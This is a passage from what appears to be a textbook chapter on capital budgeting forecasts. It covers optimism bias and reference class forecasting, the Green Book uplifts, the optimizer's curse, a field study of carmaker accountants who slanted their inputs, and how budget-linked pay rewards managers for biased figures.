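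Projects also finished late and attracted fewer users than planned. Construction of 112 buildings took 32% longer than forecast on average, and 132 rail lines carried 25% fewer passengers. Only 21 buildings had usable figures for benefits, such as visitor numbers. They fell short by 4% on average, but one in five fell short by more than 48%.

Comparable data on companies are scarce, partly because companies rarely want competitors to see their forecasts. Much of the evidence is managers' opinions. *Appendix C Actors and Processes*, a review of research on cost overruns, describes a survey of Fortune 500 companies by Pruitt and Gitman. Of the managers who replied, 78.5% thought people requesting investment typically overestimated revenues, 43% thought they underestimated costs, and 61.2% thought actual profits tended to fall below the estimate. Managers may remember disappointments better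 than successes, and these percentages do not measure the size of the error.

When forecasts are public, as in some takeovers, anyone can compare them with the results. *Behavioral strategy in the wild* (Borchardt, Kamzabek and Lovallo, 2022) describes how the South African retailer Woolworths Holdings bought the Australian department store David Jones for A$2.1bn in 2014. Management expected an earnings margin of at least 10%, but the business achieved 4% and later 2%. Management then lowered its forecast to between 7% and 9%, and the margin was again 2%. Borchardt and colleagues chose this case because it failed, so it shows how long optimism can last despite bad results, but not how common it is. McKinsey cites an analysis of start-ups in many industries, in which more than 80% missed their market-share targets.

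### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure with five steps:

1. **Choose the class.** Find completed projects similar enough to be comparable and numerous enough to show a pattern. The Department for Transport's consultants regard fewer than 20 as too few.
2. **Collect the outcomes.** For each project, divide the final cost by the estimate made at the same stage as the new one, in the same year's prices, and subtract 1.
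3. **Build the distribution.** Sort the overruns from lowest to highest, so that anyone can read off what share of projects stayed below a given percentage.
4. **Place the project.** Assume that it will behave like a typical member of the class unless there is evidence that it differs.
5. **Read the uplift.** Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and add the matching percentage to the estimate.

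The company has built only a few plants, so suppose it uses the 149 buildings in the Department for Transport's data instead. They include stations, offices and museums, so they are only a rough match for a factory. The right figure to adjust is engineering's $52m, because it contains no contingency. The $54.4m average of engineering's three cases already allows for some overruns, so adding an uplift to it would count them twice.

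| Purpose | Uplift | Construction cost | NPV if the factory sells 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with an even chance of an overrun | 13% | $58.8m | +$1.9m |
| Budget with a 20% chance of an overrun | 84% | $95.7m | −$35.0m |
| Average cost, for the expected NPV | 44% | $74.9m | −$14.2m |

The board may choose either budget, depending on how much risk it will accept. Calculating an expected NPV requires the mean, which the consultants also recommend for economic appraisals. Adding the sales staff's three demand cases lowers the expected NPV to −$21.8m.

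The class also provides a check on engineering's range. Engineering's most expensive case was $64m, a 23% overrun, and it gave that case a 30% chance. But one in five buildings in the class overran by more than 84%, which would take the factory above $95m. Unless engineering has a good reason to rule that out, such as a fixed-price contract or a design the company has built before, its range is too narrow at the top.

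The same steps work for delays. If the company plans to build the factory in two years, the median delay for buildings (5%) would add about five weeks, and the 80th percentile (68%) about 16 months.

### How the Green Book handles optimism

British departments must follow a version of this procedure. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance on appraising public spending, requires them to adjust explicitly for optimism bias at the outset of an appraisal, by raising estimates of cost and duration and lowering estimates of benefits. Departments should base the percentage adjustments on their own past forecast errors or those of similar bodies.

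A department without its own record of similar projects can use generic percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. These come from a 2002 study in which the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. For construction costs, the starting uplift is 24% for a standard building, 51% for a non-standard one and 66% for non-standard civil engineering. For equipment and systems development, it is 200%. The Treasury last published this guidance in April 2013, and the percentages are still in use.

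HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies them to an unusual civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100m. The 66% uplift raises this to £166m. The planners then identify a risk that would cost £30m and prevent it by spending £10m. The core cost becomes £110m, the uplift falls to £36m, and the total is £146m. The £36m becomes a contingency, which the Treasury says departments should typically not hand to the project. Park mentions that managers tend to spend any money they are given for contingencies, and withholding the £36m reduces that danger.

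Letting planners reduce the uplift is sensible in principle, since a team that has removed a risk should not have to budget for it, but it is hard to know how much reduction a precaution deserves. In one example from HM Treasury's optimism bias guidance, a specialist hospital has an initial estimate of £100m and an uplift of 51%. Precautions costing less than £1m cut the uplift to 39%, which lowers the total by about £11m. Under the guidance, any such reduction needs independent checks first, but its size is still a judgement. Cantarelli and colleagues found no statistical basis for deciding how many precautions justify a given cut.

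Under the guidance, the uplift for a non-standard building should also fall to about 4% by the time the contract is awarded. That looks optimistic against the Department for Transport's data, in which the median overrun on buildings was 13% whether the consultants measured it from the earliest business case or the final one. Only the largest overruns became less common as planning advanced. Twenty-five British buildings overran by 26% on average, measured from the final business case.

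The Green Book also defines a central estimate as the most likely value, though it allows expected values. A department that follows it can therefore start from the mode and rely on the uplift to cover the difference between the mode and the mean.

### Whether uplifts have improved forecasts

To test the British uplifts, Park examined 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after the uplifts became mandatory in 2003 and that were complete before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in the Mott MacDonald study of earlier projects. Of the 39 projects, 62% stayed within budgets intended to give them an even chance of doing so.

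Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation without a reference class. Their budgets were supposed to give a 70% chance of avoiding an overrun, but only 53% of the projects avoided one. One would expect this result if the planners had entered optimistic ranges into a sound simulation.

The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the improvement. The earlier figure covered many kinds of public projects, while Park's covered only transport. The Treasury's guidance describes its percentages as averages from the outline business case, whereas Park measured overruns from the approval of construction, when the design was finished and less could change. Park's budgets included contingency, so some of the improvement came from larger budgets rather than lower costs. Park also left out canceled projects, which may have been among the worst.

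Even if the average error has shrunk, individual projects remain unpredictable. Results in Park's British sample ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. An uplift corrects only the central estimate, so the company still needs a range around it.

Other tests have mostly favored the method. Bayram and Al-Jibouri calculated uplifts from three-quarters of 420 Turkish building projects and applied them to the rest. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the originals, most clearly before design. A study for the Department for Transport found that its existing uplifts and contingencies for rail produced reasonably accurate estimates, with costs rising by 7% on average as projects advanced.

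Some of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed found the method ineffective or unnecessary. Themsen followed a Danish public project worth billions of kroner and concluded that the method had not improved its estimates, because the people preparing them had interests of their own. Fridgeirsson saw no need for it in Iceland, where the road authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate. Jenkins and colleagues studied 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank and found that uplifts screened out some that would have lost money but also some that would have paid off, and overall economic performance did not improve. A company that rejects the factory because of a 44% uplift could also be turning down a profitable project.

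### Choosing the class and protecting the estimate

The result depends heavily on the class. Here is the factory's expected NPV, using the three demand cases, with average uplifts from four classes that an analyst could defend:

| Class | Average uplift | Construction cost | Expected NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, standard building | 24% | $64.5m | −$11.4m |
| 25 British buildings | 26% | $65.5m | −$12.4m |
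| 149 buildings worldwide | 44% | $74.9m | −$21.8m |
| Treasury, non-standard building | 51% | $78.5m | −$25.4m |

All four lead to the same decision, because the factory's receipts are worth only $53.1m on average and any uplift above 2% makes the expected NPV negative. For a project with a larger margin, the choice of class could change the decision, and a sponsor would have a reason to argue for the 24%. Somebody other than the sponsor should therefore choose the class before seeing the uplifts.

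A narrow reference class is more relevant but contains fewer projects. In one test by Batselier and Vanhoucke, the most similar class, made up of projects from the same company, gave the most accurate cost forecasts. But Servranckx and colleagues, who studied 52 projects, warned that each extra condition for including a project shrinks the class and makes its results less reliable. Walczak and Majchrzak tried the method on 65 projects at a chemical company and found it suitable only for large projects that fell into uniform groups.

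Uplifts based on few projects can be unstable. The consultants had data on only six British bridges and tunnels, which overran by 60% on average, so they recommended using the international figure of 28% instead. Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) set the rail uplift for a 50% chance of an overrun at 40%, based on 46 projects. By 2020 the reference class had grown to 355 projects and that uplift had fallen to 19%. The uplift for a 20% chance of an overrun rose only from 57% to 60%.

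The records can also be old, or less detailed than they look. The buildings class includes projects from as early as 1851. For each of rail, roads, buildings, and bridges and tunnels, the 80th percentile is 61 points higher for estimates from the earliest business case than for those from the final one. Four separate samples are unlikely to match so exactly, so the consultants probably calculated a single adjustment for early estimates and added it to each class.

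Sponsors often object that their project is unique, and some are right. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power plant, for example. Brown, Lux and Cowan suggest comparing such plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. If the factory used an untried process, its reference class would be other first-of-a-kind plants, and the company should expect larger overruns than for an ordinary building. However, the record of any class leaves out events that have never happened to its members.

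The company can still use its engineers' knowledge. Some researchers start with a forecast based on similar projects and revise it as evidence about the particular project arrives. Kim and Reinschmidt found this more accurate for one bridge than using either source alone.

Sponsors who expect an uplift can also lower their estimates to offset it. If a sponsor expects the company to add 44%, they can submit $36.1m instead of $52m, and the adjusted figure will be $52m. Several of the papers that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed mention this danger. Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where people distort estimates on purpose. Kahneman told Park that it could still work if independent bodies did the check.

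One defense is to forecast from the final costs of similar projects instead of their overruns. In the Treasury's example, road planners rank comparable roads by cost and take the figure that only one in ten exceeded. For the factory, the analyst could collect the cost of completed plants per unit of yearly capacity. Engineering's estimate is $520 a unit. If the median plant cost $600 a unit in today's prices, the forecast is $60m, and the sponsor cannot lower it by submitting a smaller estimate.

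### Overruns without optimism

Critics of the method dispute that optimism causes most overruns. Peter Love and colleagues blame complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. They also point out that teams estimate large projects, whereas the original experiments tested individuals.

Ordinary error would produce about as many underruns as overruns, but seven or eight in ten construction projects overran. Several things besides optimism could contribute to this imbalance.

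A change of scope can push the final cost above an accurate estimate, as when a company adds a second loading bay halfway through construction. Such additions are common, so the budget should allow for them. The NPV should then include the extra earnings they bring, or the cost uplift will make the project look worse than it is.

Another cause of overruns is the use of most likely values as estimates, because skewed costs like the warehouse's tend to exceed them. The IT projects look like an extreme case of such skew. Their median overrun was zero, so the typical estimate was about right, but the mean overrun was 42% because a minority of projects cost far more than estimated.

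#### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the best estimate can produce overruns even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose the company is comparing three sites for the factory, which would really cost $60m at any of them. With sales of 100,000 units, its true NPV is +$0.7m. Each cost estimate is independent and equally likely to be $8m too low or $8m too high, so the estimates are right on average. For each site, engineering reports either $52m, which gives an NPV of +$8.7m, or $68m, which gives −$7.3m.

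The company picks the site with the lowest estimate. The chance that all three estimates are too high is (½)³, or one in eight, so seven times in eight the winning estimate is $52m:

Average winning estimate = 7/8 × 52 + 1/8 × 68 = $54m

The company will on average spend $6m more than it expected. Seven out of eight such projects will overrun, by 15% each, even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest. With two sites the company would spend $4m more than expected on average, and with ten almost $8m more, because a longer list is more likely to include an estimate that is too low.

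The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. A similar effect can occur in acquisitions, where a buyer is most likely to pursue the target it has overvalued most. Borchardt and colleagues mention a related "valuator's curse", which Yoo and McCardle proposed as a rational explanation for overpriced deals.

The correction is to move each estimate toward the average for projects of its kind, and to move unreliable estimates further:

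Corrected NPV = average + w × (estimated NPV − average)

w = variance of true NPVs / (variance of true NPVs + variance of estimating errors)

Suppose the company's past projects had true NPVs averaging $1m with a standard deviation of $6m, and its estimates had errors with a standard deviation of $8m. Then w = 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36, and the factory's estimated NPV falls from +$8.7m to 1 + 0.36 × 7.7, or about +$3.8m. For a more familiar project with an estimated NPV of +$7m and errors with a standard deviation of $3m, w is 0.8 and the corrected NPV is +$5.8m. The correction puts the familiar project ahead, although its original estimate was lower.

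A company can look for selection effects in its own records by comparing projects that won a competition with projects that had no rivals, such as repairs required by law. If the projects without rivals overrun as much as the others, selection is probably not the main cause of the overruns.

Reference class forecasting doesn't need to separate the causes of overruns. The completed projects also went through selection, so their overruns already include the average effect of optimism, scope changes and the optimizer's curse. Applying a full uplift and then shrinking the same estimate would correct for the optimizer's curse twice. Because the uplift is based on an average, it will still be too high for a factory that was the only proposal considered and too low for one that the company picked from a list of fifty.

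## Finding inputs chosen to support a preferred answer

An uplift based on past projects allows for the average bias in a class of proposals, but it doesn't show the board whether anyone slanted the figures in a particular proposal. Suppose the factory's product sells for $500, and the sponsor raises the margin from $200 to $220 a unit, arguing that customers will accept a 4% price rise. The factory then earns an extra $2m a year, worth $7.6m today. The single-figure NPV rises from +$8.7m to +$16.2m, and the simulated average rises from −$1.3m to +$5.5m.

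The sponsor may believe the $220 figure, but a reviewer can look for signs that somebody chose it for its effect on the result.

### How deliberate bias differs from optimism

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, call honest over-optimism "delusion" and deliberate slanting "deception". The two differ in motive, pattern and remedy:

| | Optimism bias | Deliberate bias |
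|---|---|---|
| Motive | The estimator believes the figure | The estimator wants approval, money or a particular decision |
| Pattern | Errors are largest where people get little feedback on past forecasts | Errors are largest where a better-looking figure pays and outsiders cannot check it |
| Remedy | Feedback and the record of similar projects | Independent checks, and rules that make a slanted forecast costly to its author |

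They argue that deception becomes more likely when the people who propose a project know more than the people who pay for it and want different things. Time horizons also matter, because politicians face an election every four years or so, while a large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to its opening. Likewise, the factory's sponsor might have moved to another post before anyone could compare the $220 with the margin the company actually earned.

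Some forecasters have only one of the two problems. Owners of small start-ups mostly fool themselves. A third of entrepreneurs think success is certain, although most such ventures fail. Computer-game companies release games often enough to know how long the work takes, but to discourage customers from buying a rival's game, they keep announcing release dates that they then miss.

Transport projects offer some evidence that incentives matter. Rail projects typically compete for a limited national budget, whereas highway agencies usually receive a block of money to spend on roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that, in a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the roads. People who slant forecasts seldom admit it, so the true shares could be higher. Planners also build more roads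 than railways, so practice may explain some of the difference. Roads overrun even without this incentive, as eight in ten did in the Department for Transport's data, so competition for money seems to add to optimism rather than replace it.

Eurotunnel, the private operator of the tunnel under the English Channel, sold shares to the public in 1987. It told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast after adjusting for inflation. The share price more than tripled in the first year and a half, fell by two-thirds when the overruns appeared, and fell by another two-thirds when it became clear that the revenue forecasts were just as biased. Original investors who held on were left with roughly a third of their money. Eurotunnel stopped paying interest on its loans in 1995 and did not recover from the financial restructuring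 that followed until 2007. A later analysis estimated the tunnel's NPV to the British economy at −$17.8bn.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that deception weighed more heavily than delusion in the largest public projects, including this tunnel. They note that the low figures helped to get it started, which establishes a motive. But honest planners could also have underestimated the longest tunnel of its kind in Europe. A higher private estimate from the time would be much stronger evidence of deception, and they do not cite one.

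Construction of the Sydney Opera House began in 1959 on a published budget of A$7m, and the building cost A$102m. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, told Flyvbjerg that politicians had published an eighth of the real budget to win approval. By his account, the real overrun was only about 100%, and politics accounted for the rest of the famous 1,400%. Utzon was defending his father, so he is not a neutral witness. His claim is still relevant because the clearest sign of deliberate bias is two figures for the same quantity, one that planners believe and one that they show to decision-makers.

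### Inside a carmaker's accounting department

Researchers rarely get to watch people choose inputs. *How Management Accountants Purposefully Create Cash Flow Forecasts in Capital Budgeting* (Wouters and Stadtherr, 2024) is an exception. For this field study, one of the researchers worked almost full time for about three years in a carmaker's department of around 200 accountants who dealt only with product development. He did much the same work as his colleagues and helped senior accountants prepare forecasts for two large decisions. The researchers changed the amounts to disguise the company, so the figures illustrate the methods but not the actual sums involved.

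The carmaker belonged to a group with two sister brands, and one decision was whether brands should share platforms in two size classes, one with high sales and one with low sales. A platform is the lower part of a car's body, to which the engine, transmission, axles and seats connect. The senior accountant in charge had a view before the forecasts existed. In the high-volume class, he doubted that sharing was worth a fight. In the low-volume class, he told colleagues that two platforms made "absolutely no sense", and he was willing to adopt the sister brand's platform because he expected that brand to refuse to give it up.

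The forecasts supported him on every count. This is the estimated gain or loss to the group from each move, in millions of dollars:

| Item | High-volume class: carmaker adopts sister brand's platform | Low-volume class: carmaker adopts sister brand's platform | Low-volume class: sister brand adopts carmaker's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of parts | +900 | −110 | +100 |
| Scale effects | ? | +400 | +400 |
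| Investment saved | +400 | +600 | +500 |
| Profit on engines and four-wheel drive | −1,000 | +100 | −1,000 |
| Total shown | ? | +990 | 0 |

#### How the totals came about

In the high-volume class, the carmaker could no longer have sold its strongest engine on the shared platform. Its accountant assumed 100% substitution, meaning that every customer who wanted that engine would buy the next strongest, and put the lost profit at $1,000m. In the low-volume class, the sister brand would have lost its strongest engine in the same way. Its senior accountant assumed that many customers would buy no car at all and entered a loss of $750m without showing a calculation. The carmaker's accountant accepted the figure at once, remarking that the total now came "rather exactly to (almost) zero". Spread over all the cars in each forecast, the loss is about $440 a car in the high-volume class and $2,600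 in the low-volume class. The carmaker's accountant could also have assumed that engineers would design the shared platform to take the stronger engine, at far less than $750m.

The forecast counted four-wheel drive as +$100m if the carmaker moved and −$250m if the sister brand moved. The carmaker included it as standard in the low-volume class, while most of the sister brand's customers paid extra for it. If the carmaker moved, the accountant assumed it could start charging too. With 314,000 cars, 65% of buyers choosing the option and $500 of profit on each, that comes to $102m. If the sister brand moved, the forecast assumed it would give the feature away and lose $250m, again without a calculation. Wouters and Stadtherr point out that the accountant could as reasonably have assumed that the sister brand would keep selling it as an option.

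Brands that share a platform can buy more of the same parts at lower prices. For the low-volume class, the accountant took this saving from a year-old analysis, made for another purpose, that put it at 3% to 12% of material costs. He used 4%, which gave $400m. For the high-volume class he expected a small loss but entered a question mark, because colleagues would have demanded solid evidence for a number. The total therefore also became a question mark, although the other three amounts add up to a gain of $300m from sharing.

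The 4% came from near the bottom of the available range. At 12%, the scale effects would have been $1,200m, and the option he did not want would have shown a gain of $800m instead of zero. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning, in which people search for and weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, expect people to distort the evidence no more than they need to. A reviewer who looks only for extreme figures will therefore miss many biased inputs.

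The accountants also had to decide which parts a platform dictates, because only those affect the comparison. In the high-volume class, cost experts decided that the platform dictated the axles, so the carmaker would save $110 a car by moving. The accountant did not object, saying controllers could not answer such questions. In the low-volume class he answered the question himself, arguing that each brand could keep its own axles. This took $250 a car out of the comparison and improved his preferred option by about $80m.

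Wouters and Stadtherr present all these choices as one consistent pattern, but the axles fit it only partly. Counting them in the high-volume class added about $250m to the savings from sharing, which he did not favor for axles. He may have deferred to the experts on this choice.

The transmissions made a larger difference. In an early version of the low-volume forecast, the sister brand's parts cost $1,996 more per car than the carmaker's. The sister brand's accountant objected by email and asked for a new diagram. Over the next few weeks the carmaker's accountant concluded that a shared platform could take either brand's transmission, reclassified several other parts, and reduced the difference to $367, which he rounded to $350. The later figure may well rest on better engineering. But at $1,996 a car, with everything else unchanged, the carmaker's move would have been worth about $473m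 and the sister brand's about $469m, leaving almost no financial reason to prefer one platform to the other.

#### The band around the total

The slide for the preferred option showed a range of plus or minus 20% around the $990m, from $792m to $1,188m. The accountant explained that if anyone complained about one small element, he could reply that even a 20% error left considerable money to save.

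A band set as a percentage of a positive total stays above zero unless the percentage is 100 or more. Around the factory's inflated NPV of $16.2m, the same band runs from $13.0m to $19.5m, and it would look equally safe around any other positive figure. The carmaker's band was also unrelated to the uncertainty of the inputs. The change in the cost of parts from $1,996 to $350 a car alone accounted for more than half of the $990m.

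#### The $1,000 car

The carmaker also had to choose between a single technical design for electric and conventional cars and a separate design for each. A different senior accountant prepared this forecast. Engineering, marketing and production all wanted the single design, and he thought they were ignoring its drawbacks, chiefly that it made conventional cars taller and heavier. He insisted on pricing these drawbacks. The cost experts counted 40 extra kilograms at about $4 each, European fines of $95 per gram of excess carbon dioxide and a 3% allowance for complexity, and estimated the total at $800 to $1,000 a car. The slide for the executive board gave "approx. $1,000".

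That figure swayed the board. The chief executive said he was "struggling hugely with a burden of a thousand" dollars on each conventional car, and the company eventually chose separate designs. Yet the same slide contained the net earnings of both options:

| Scenario | Separate designs | Single design |
|---|---|---|
| Every model in both versions, 2.0m cars | $2.1bn | $3.1bn |
| Some models only as electric cars, 1.8m cars | $1.3bn | $1.4bn |

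The single design earned more in both scenarios. The $1,000 was probably already included in these totals, since the single design's margins were $0.9bn lower in each scenario. The board considered the margins too uncertain to decide the matter but was convinced by a cost per car from the same forecast.

The accountant had also influenced the investment figures. Three departments first estimated that separate designs would need about twice the investment of a single one. He refused to use these estimates, arguing that they were too large and too uncertain, and the departments then submitted much lower ones. At twice the investment, separate designs would have lost about $0.5bn in the 2.0m-car scenario.

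The sales manager expected separate designs to sell 10% fewer cars and wanted to compare $3.1bn with $1.3bn. The accountant suspected a slant, so he added a scenario that compared the designs at equal volumes instead. That was sensible if the sales forecast was biased. But if the sales manager was right that the company could not offer every model both ways with separate designs, the accountant had removed a real disadvantage from the comparison.

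#### What the accountants wanted

Bonuses do not explain these choices, because the accountant who handled the platforms was paid partly on the carmaker's overall results and partly on how he carried out his tasks, and neither part depended on which option won. He knew that a competitor with 30% to 40% more revenue spent about the same on research and development, and he told colleagues that putting both cars on one platform would be "something really good for the company". Wouters and Stadtherr decline to call the accountants' conduct manipulation, because the accountants believed they were defending the company's finances against departments that cared more about technology and brand image.

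Wouters and Stadtherr inferred the accountants' intent, since no accountant said that he had picked a figure for its effect. They based this on the direction of the choices, how easily the accountants could have chosen otherwise, and the impressions of the researcher who worked beside them. That researcher had helped to prepare the forecasts, and the carmaker funded his post, though his co-author remained an outsider and repeatedly questioned his explanations. The study also covers only one department, so it cannot show how common such choices are.

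A slanted forecast can do harm even when the planner means well. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe public planners who understate costs because they believe a project will benefit society, or because they think a low budget will keep contractors thrifty. The researchers object that a project with inflated figures may lose money or displace another that would have earned more. The accountants could not rule out either outcome, because they had formed their preferences before doing the calculations that could have tested them.

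### Why managers slant cash flow forecasts

Surveys cover more companies than a field study can but in far less detail. Turner and Guilding (2012), in *Factors affecting biasing of capital budgeting cash flow forecasts*, surveyed hotels that one company owns and another operates under contract. The operator proposes an investment and the owner pays for it. Forecasts were more biased where:

- the reserve fund for furniture and equipment was too small, or the operator could not easily draw on it
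- the operator's contract was closer to its end
- the owner and operator relied heavily on payback, the time an investment takes to return its cost
- non-financial factors carried more weight in the decision.

The links with the reserve fund and the contract fit a simple explanation. An operator without easy access to a reserve has to win approval for each refurbishment, and one whose contract is ending may leave before the results come in. The link with payback is less obvious, but a sponsor can meet a payback rule by raising only the first few years of forecast cash flow. The main analysis used 71 responses and compared survey answers with one another, so it cannot prove that any of these conditions caused the bias.

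An earlier survey, *Benchmarking Hotel Capital Budgeting Practices to Practices Applied in Non-Hotel Companies* (Guilding and Lamminmaki, 2007), found that managers were more inclined to inflate expected cash inflows than to deflate them. This tendency was weaker in hotels than in other companies, even though hotels' checks on completed projects were less advanced.

Bias also seems to grow where outsiders cannot check a figure. IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias* describes a study of forecasts by American companies seeking venture capital. On average, their profit forecasts were too high by 35% after one year, 67% after three and 122% after five. Five-year revenue forecasts were 305% too high in biotechnology but only 3% too high in retail, where investors can compare a company with many similar ones. Biotechnology revenue is also harder to predict, so the gap does not prove that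 the companies deliberately slanted their forecasts.

Managers can also deliberately bias forecasts downward. A manager whose bonus depends on beating a budget has a reason to forecast low, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Games Managers Play at Budget Time* calls sandbagging. *Budgeting biases and profit expectations* (Schäffer, 2025) found, in company data for 2013 to 2019, that profit forecasts were biased 14% to 27% downward where budgets mattered one standard deviation more in judging managers. The head of sales could therefore inflate demand in the factory model and, a few months later, understate it in the annual budget. Comparing the two forecasts is a useful test for this bias.

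#### What experiments add

In the laboratory, researchers know the true value of each project and can see who lies. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, had two or three participants act as managers who each reported on a project of their own. A decision maker could accept only one project. The manager whose project won earned its value, and the others earned nothing. If the decision maker rejected them all, everybody drew a new project. A manager with a poor project could therefore call it good and perhaps earn a little at once, or admit that it was poor and hope for a better one in the next round. If the other managers are honest, admitting it pays when

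l ≤ h × rⁿ⁻¹ / (1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

Here l is the value of a poor project, h the value of a good one, r the probability of drawing a poor one and n the number of managers. With h at $10 and r at 90%, the right-hand side is $4.74 for two managers and $2.99 for three. A manager should therefore admit to a poor project worth $2 in either case, but should lie about one worth $5 when there are two managers.

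Participants responded to these incentives, but less strongly than the formula predicts. They were honest roughly 70% to 80% of the time when the incentives favored honesty and 40% to 50% of the time when they did not. In repeated play, adding a third manager reduced honesty by 21 to 24 percentage points. Honesty also declined slightly over ten rounds.

But competition does not always increase lying. In an experiment reported in *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts* (Brüggen and Luft, 2011), three participants each proposed a project, and there was enough money for one, two or all three. They misrepresented their projects most when there was money for two. With money for only one, a lie was less likely to succeed, and some participants apparently decided it was not worth telling. Both results can be right, because Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues varied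 the number of rivals and gave losers another chance.

Distrust can make matters worse. Ostermaier (2016) found that managers who faced limits on capital misreported in response, partly to retaliate, though their reluctance to lie restrained them. That reluctance may be weaker in a real company, because laboratory participants have to state something they know is false, while the carmaker's accountants only had to choose among assumptions that nobody could disprove.

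### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer does not have to prove intent. It is enough to find out whether the answer depends on choices that somebody could as easily have made the other way. The carmaker's forecasts suggest four checks:

1. Compare how the model treats the same item in each option.
2. List every item that has no number, and add up the ones that do.
3. Trace each important input to its source, and compare successive versions of the model.
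4. Reverse all the doubtful choices together.

The reviewer first compares the factory with outsourcing, which earned $20 a unit and had an NPV of +$7.6m. The sponsor's new slide shows this next to +$16.2m for the factory. But if customers will pay 4% more, they will pay it whoever makes the product. The margin on outsourced units then doubles to $40, and the NPV of outsourcing rises to +$15.2m. When demand and construction cost vary, the factory's average NPV is +$5.5m, and outsourcing is well ahead again.

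The reviewer next finds a line for hiring and trial production marked "to be confirmed". The operations staff think this work will cost about $3m. A blank cell counts as zero in a spreadsheet, so leaving the amount empty has the same effect as forecasting that the work will cost nothing.

To trace the $220, the reviewer should ask who supplied it, when, and whether that person had already seen the NPV. If the margin was $200 until the week after the board called +$8.7m disappointing, the sponsor should produce the price research behind the change. The reviewer should ask the same questions about estimates the team rejected. One of the carmaker's accountants accepted a $750m loss without a calculation, while the other refused estimates from three departments. A log of accepted and rejected figures, with reasons, would have made this difference in standards easy to see.

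Reversing the choices one at a time is too gentle a test. Suppose the reviewer also learns that the sponsor privately expects demand of 90,000 units:

| Change to the sponsor's version | Single-figure NPV |
|---|---|
| None | +$16.2m |
| Include $3m of start-up costs | +$13.2m |
| Return the margin to $200 | +$8.7m |
| Reduce demand to 90,000 units | +$7.9m |
| Make all three changes | −$1.9m |

The NPV turns negative only when all three corrections are made together. Any one alone leaves it comfortably positive, so a sponsor can easily concede any single correction.

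The same test on the carmaker's low-volume class, adding one change at a time, gives the following totals in millions of dollars:

| Assumptions | Carmaker adopts sister brand's platform | Sister brand adopts carmaker's platform |
|---|---|---|
| As presented | +990 | 0 |
| Parts differ by $1,996 a car, as in the early version | +473 | +469 |
| Each brand also sells four-wheel drive as it does now | +373 | +719 |
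| Scale effects are also 3% instead of 4% | +273 | +619 |

Both options still beat keeping two platforms, as the accountant concluded, but the new totals don't support his choice of platform, even with the unexplained $750m engine loss included. These totals are no more certain than his, since the early version may have been wrong about the parts, but the board can use them to see which engineering question to settle before it chooses.

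#### What the checks miss

Comparing inputs across options will not expose a sponsor who slants them all equally. If the sales staff inflate demand for both the factory and outsourcing, the ranking may look fair while both NPVs are too high. The record of similar projects is a better guard against this. Comparing versions of the model will not help if the sponsor slanted the input before the first version, and a reviewer cannot test an option that the sponsor left out.

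The checks also raise false alarms. Two classes of car can have different customers, so different substitution assumptions for them may be correct. The reviewer should treat an inconsistency as a reason to ask for evidence, not as proof of bad faith, particularly if Ostermaier is right that distrust provokes more misreporting.

Reviewers have preferences too. The carmaker's accountants checked the other departments' figures and looked harder at the ones they disliked. A second reviewer with no stake in the decision would help, as would agreeing on the checks before anyone sees the NPV. Sponsors will still learn which inconsistencies reviewers look for, and they will have a reason to hide them better as long as pay and approval rules reward an attractive forecast.

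## Removing the reward for biased figures

A sponsor who raises the factory's estimated margin from $200 to $220 a unit immediately improves the project's chance of approval, and with it their own chance of a larger department or a promotion. The company may learn the true margin too late to hold anyone to account, while a sponsor who enters $200 may lose the project. As long as that remains true, sponsors have a good reason to get around any check on the figures.

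### Pay tied to a budget

The incentive can reverse after approval. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a common bonus scheme in which a manager earns only a salary until results reach about 80% of the budget, then also earns a bonus that grows with results until they reach about 120%.

Suppose the head of sales gets $20,000 for reaching 80% of the sales target and $1,000 for each further percentage point, up to $60,000. If the factory sells 90,000 units against a target of 100,000, the bonus is $30,000. If the head of sales had talked the target down to 80,000, the same sales would earn $52,500.

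The scheme also affects what managers do once they have a target. Jensen, who worked at Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Monitor, described a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales early, then finished them there at greater cost. At a beverage company, a sales executive forecast too little demand so he could easily beat the figure, and his region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

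Jensen proposed keeping budgets for planning but no longer using them to decide pay and promotion. If the head of sales earns 50 cents for every unit sold, they earn $45,000 for selling 90,000 units whatever the target was, so they gain nothing by arguing for a low one.

Jensen admitted that there were no good estimates of the cost of budget gaming. His best example was a 1952 account by Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and estimated that ending the workers' deliberate slowdowns would raise output by 33% to 150%. Jensen concluded that gains of 50% to 100% were possible wherever such schemes existed, but one machine shop is weak evidence for so general a claim. He also cited a review by Edwin Locke, who found that about 90% of more than 500 studies of goal-setting reported benefits. Jensen replied that such studies rarely measure the cost of gaming.

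Taking away the bonus would not end the lying. In a laboratory study by Schweitzer and colleagues that Jensen described, people who had narrowly missed a goal lied about their results 48% of the time when reaching it paid money and 35% of the time when it paid nothing. People who had only been told to do their best lied 15% of the time.

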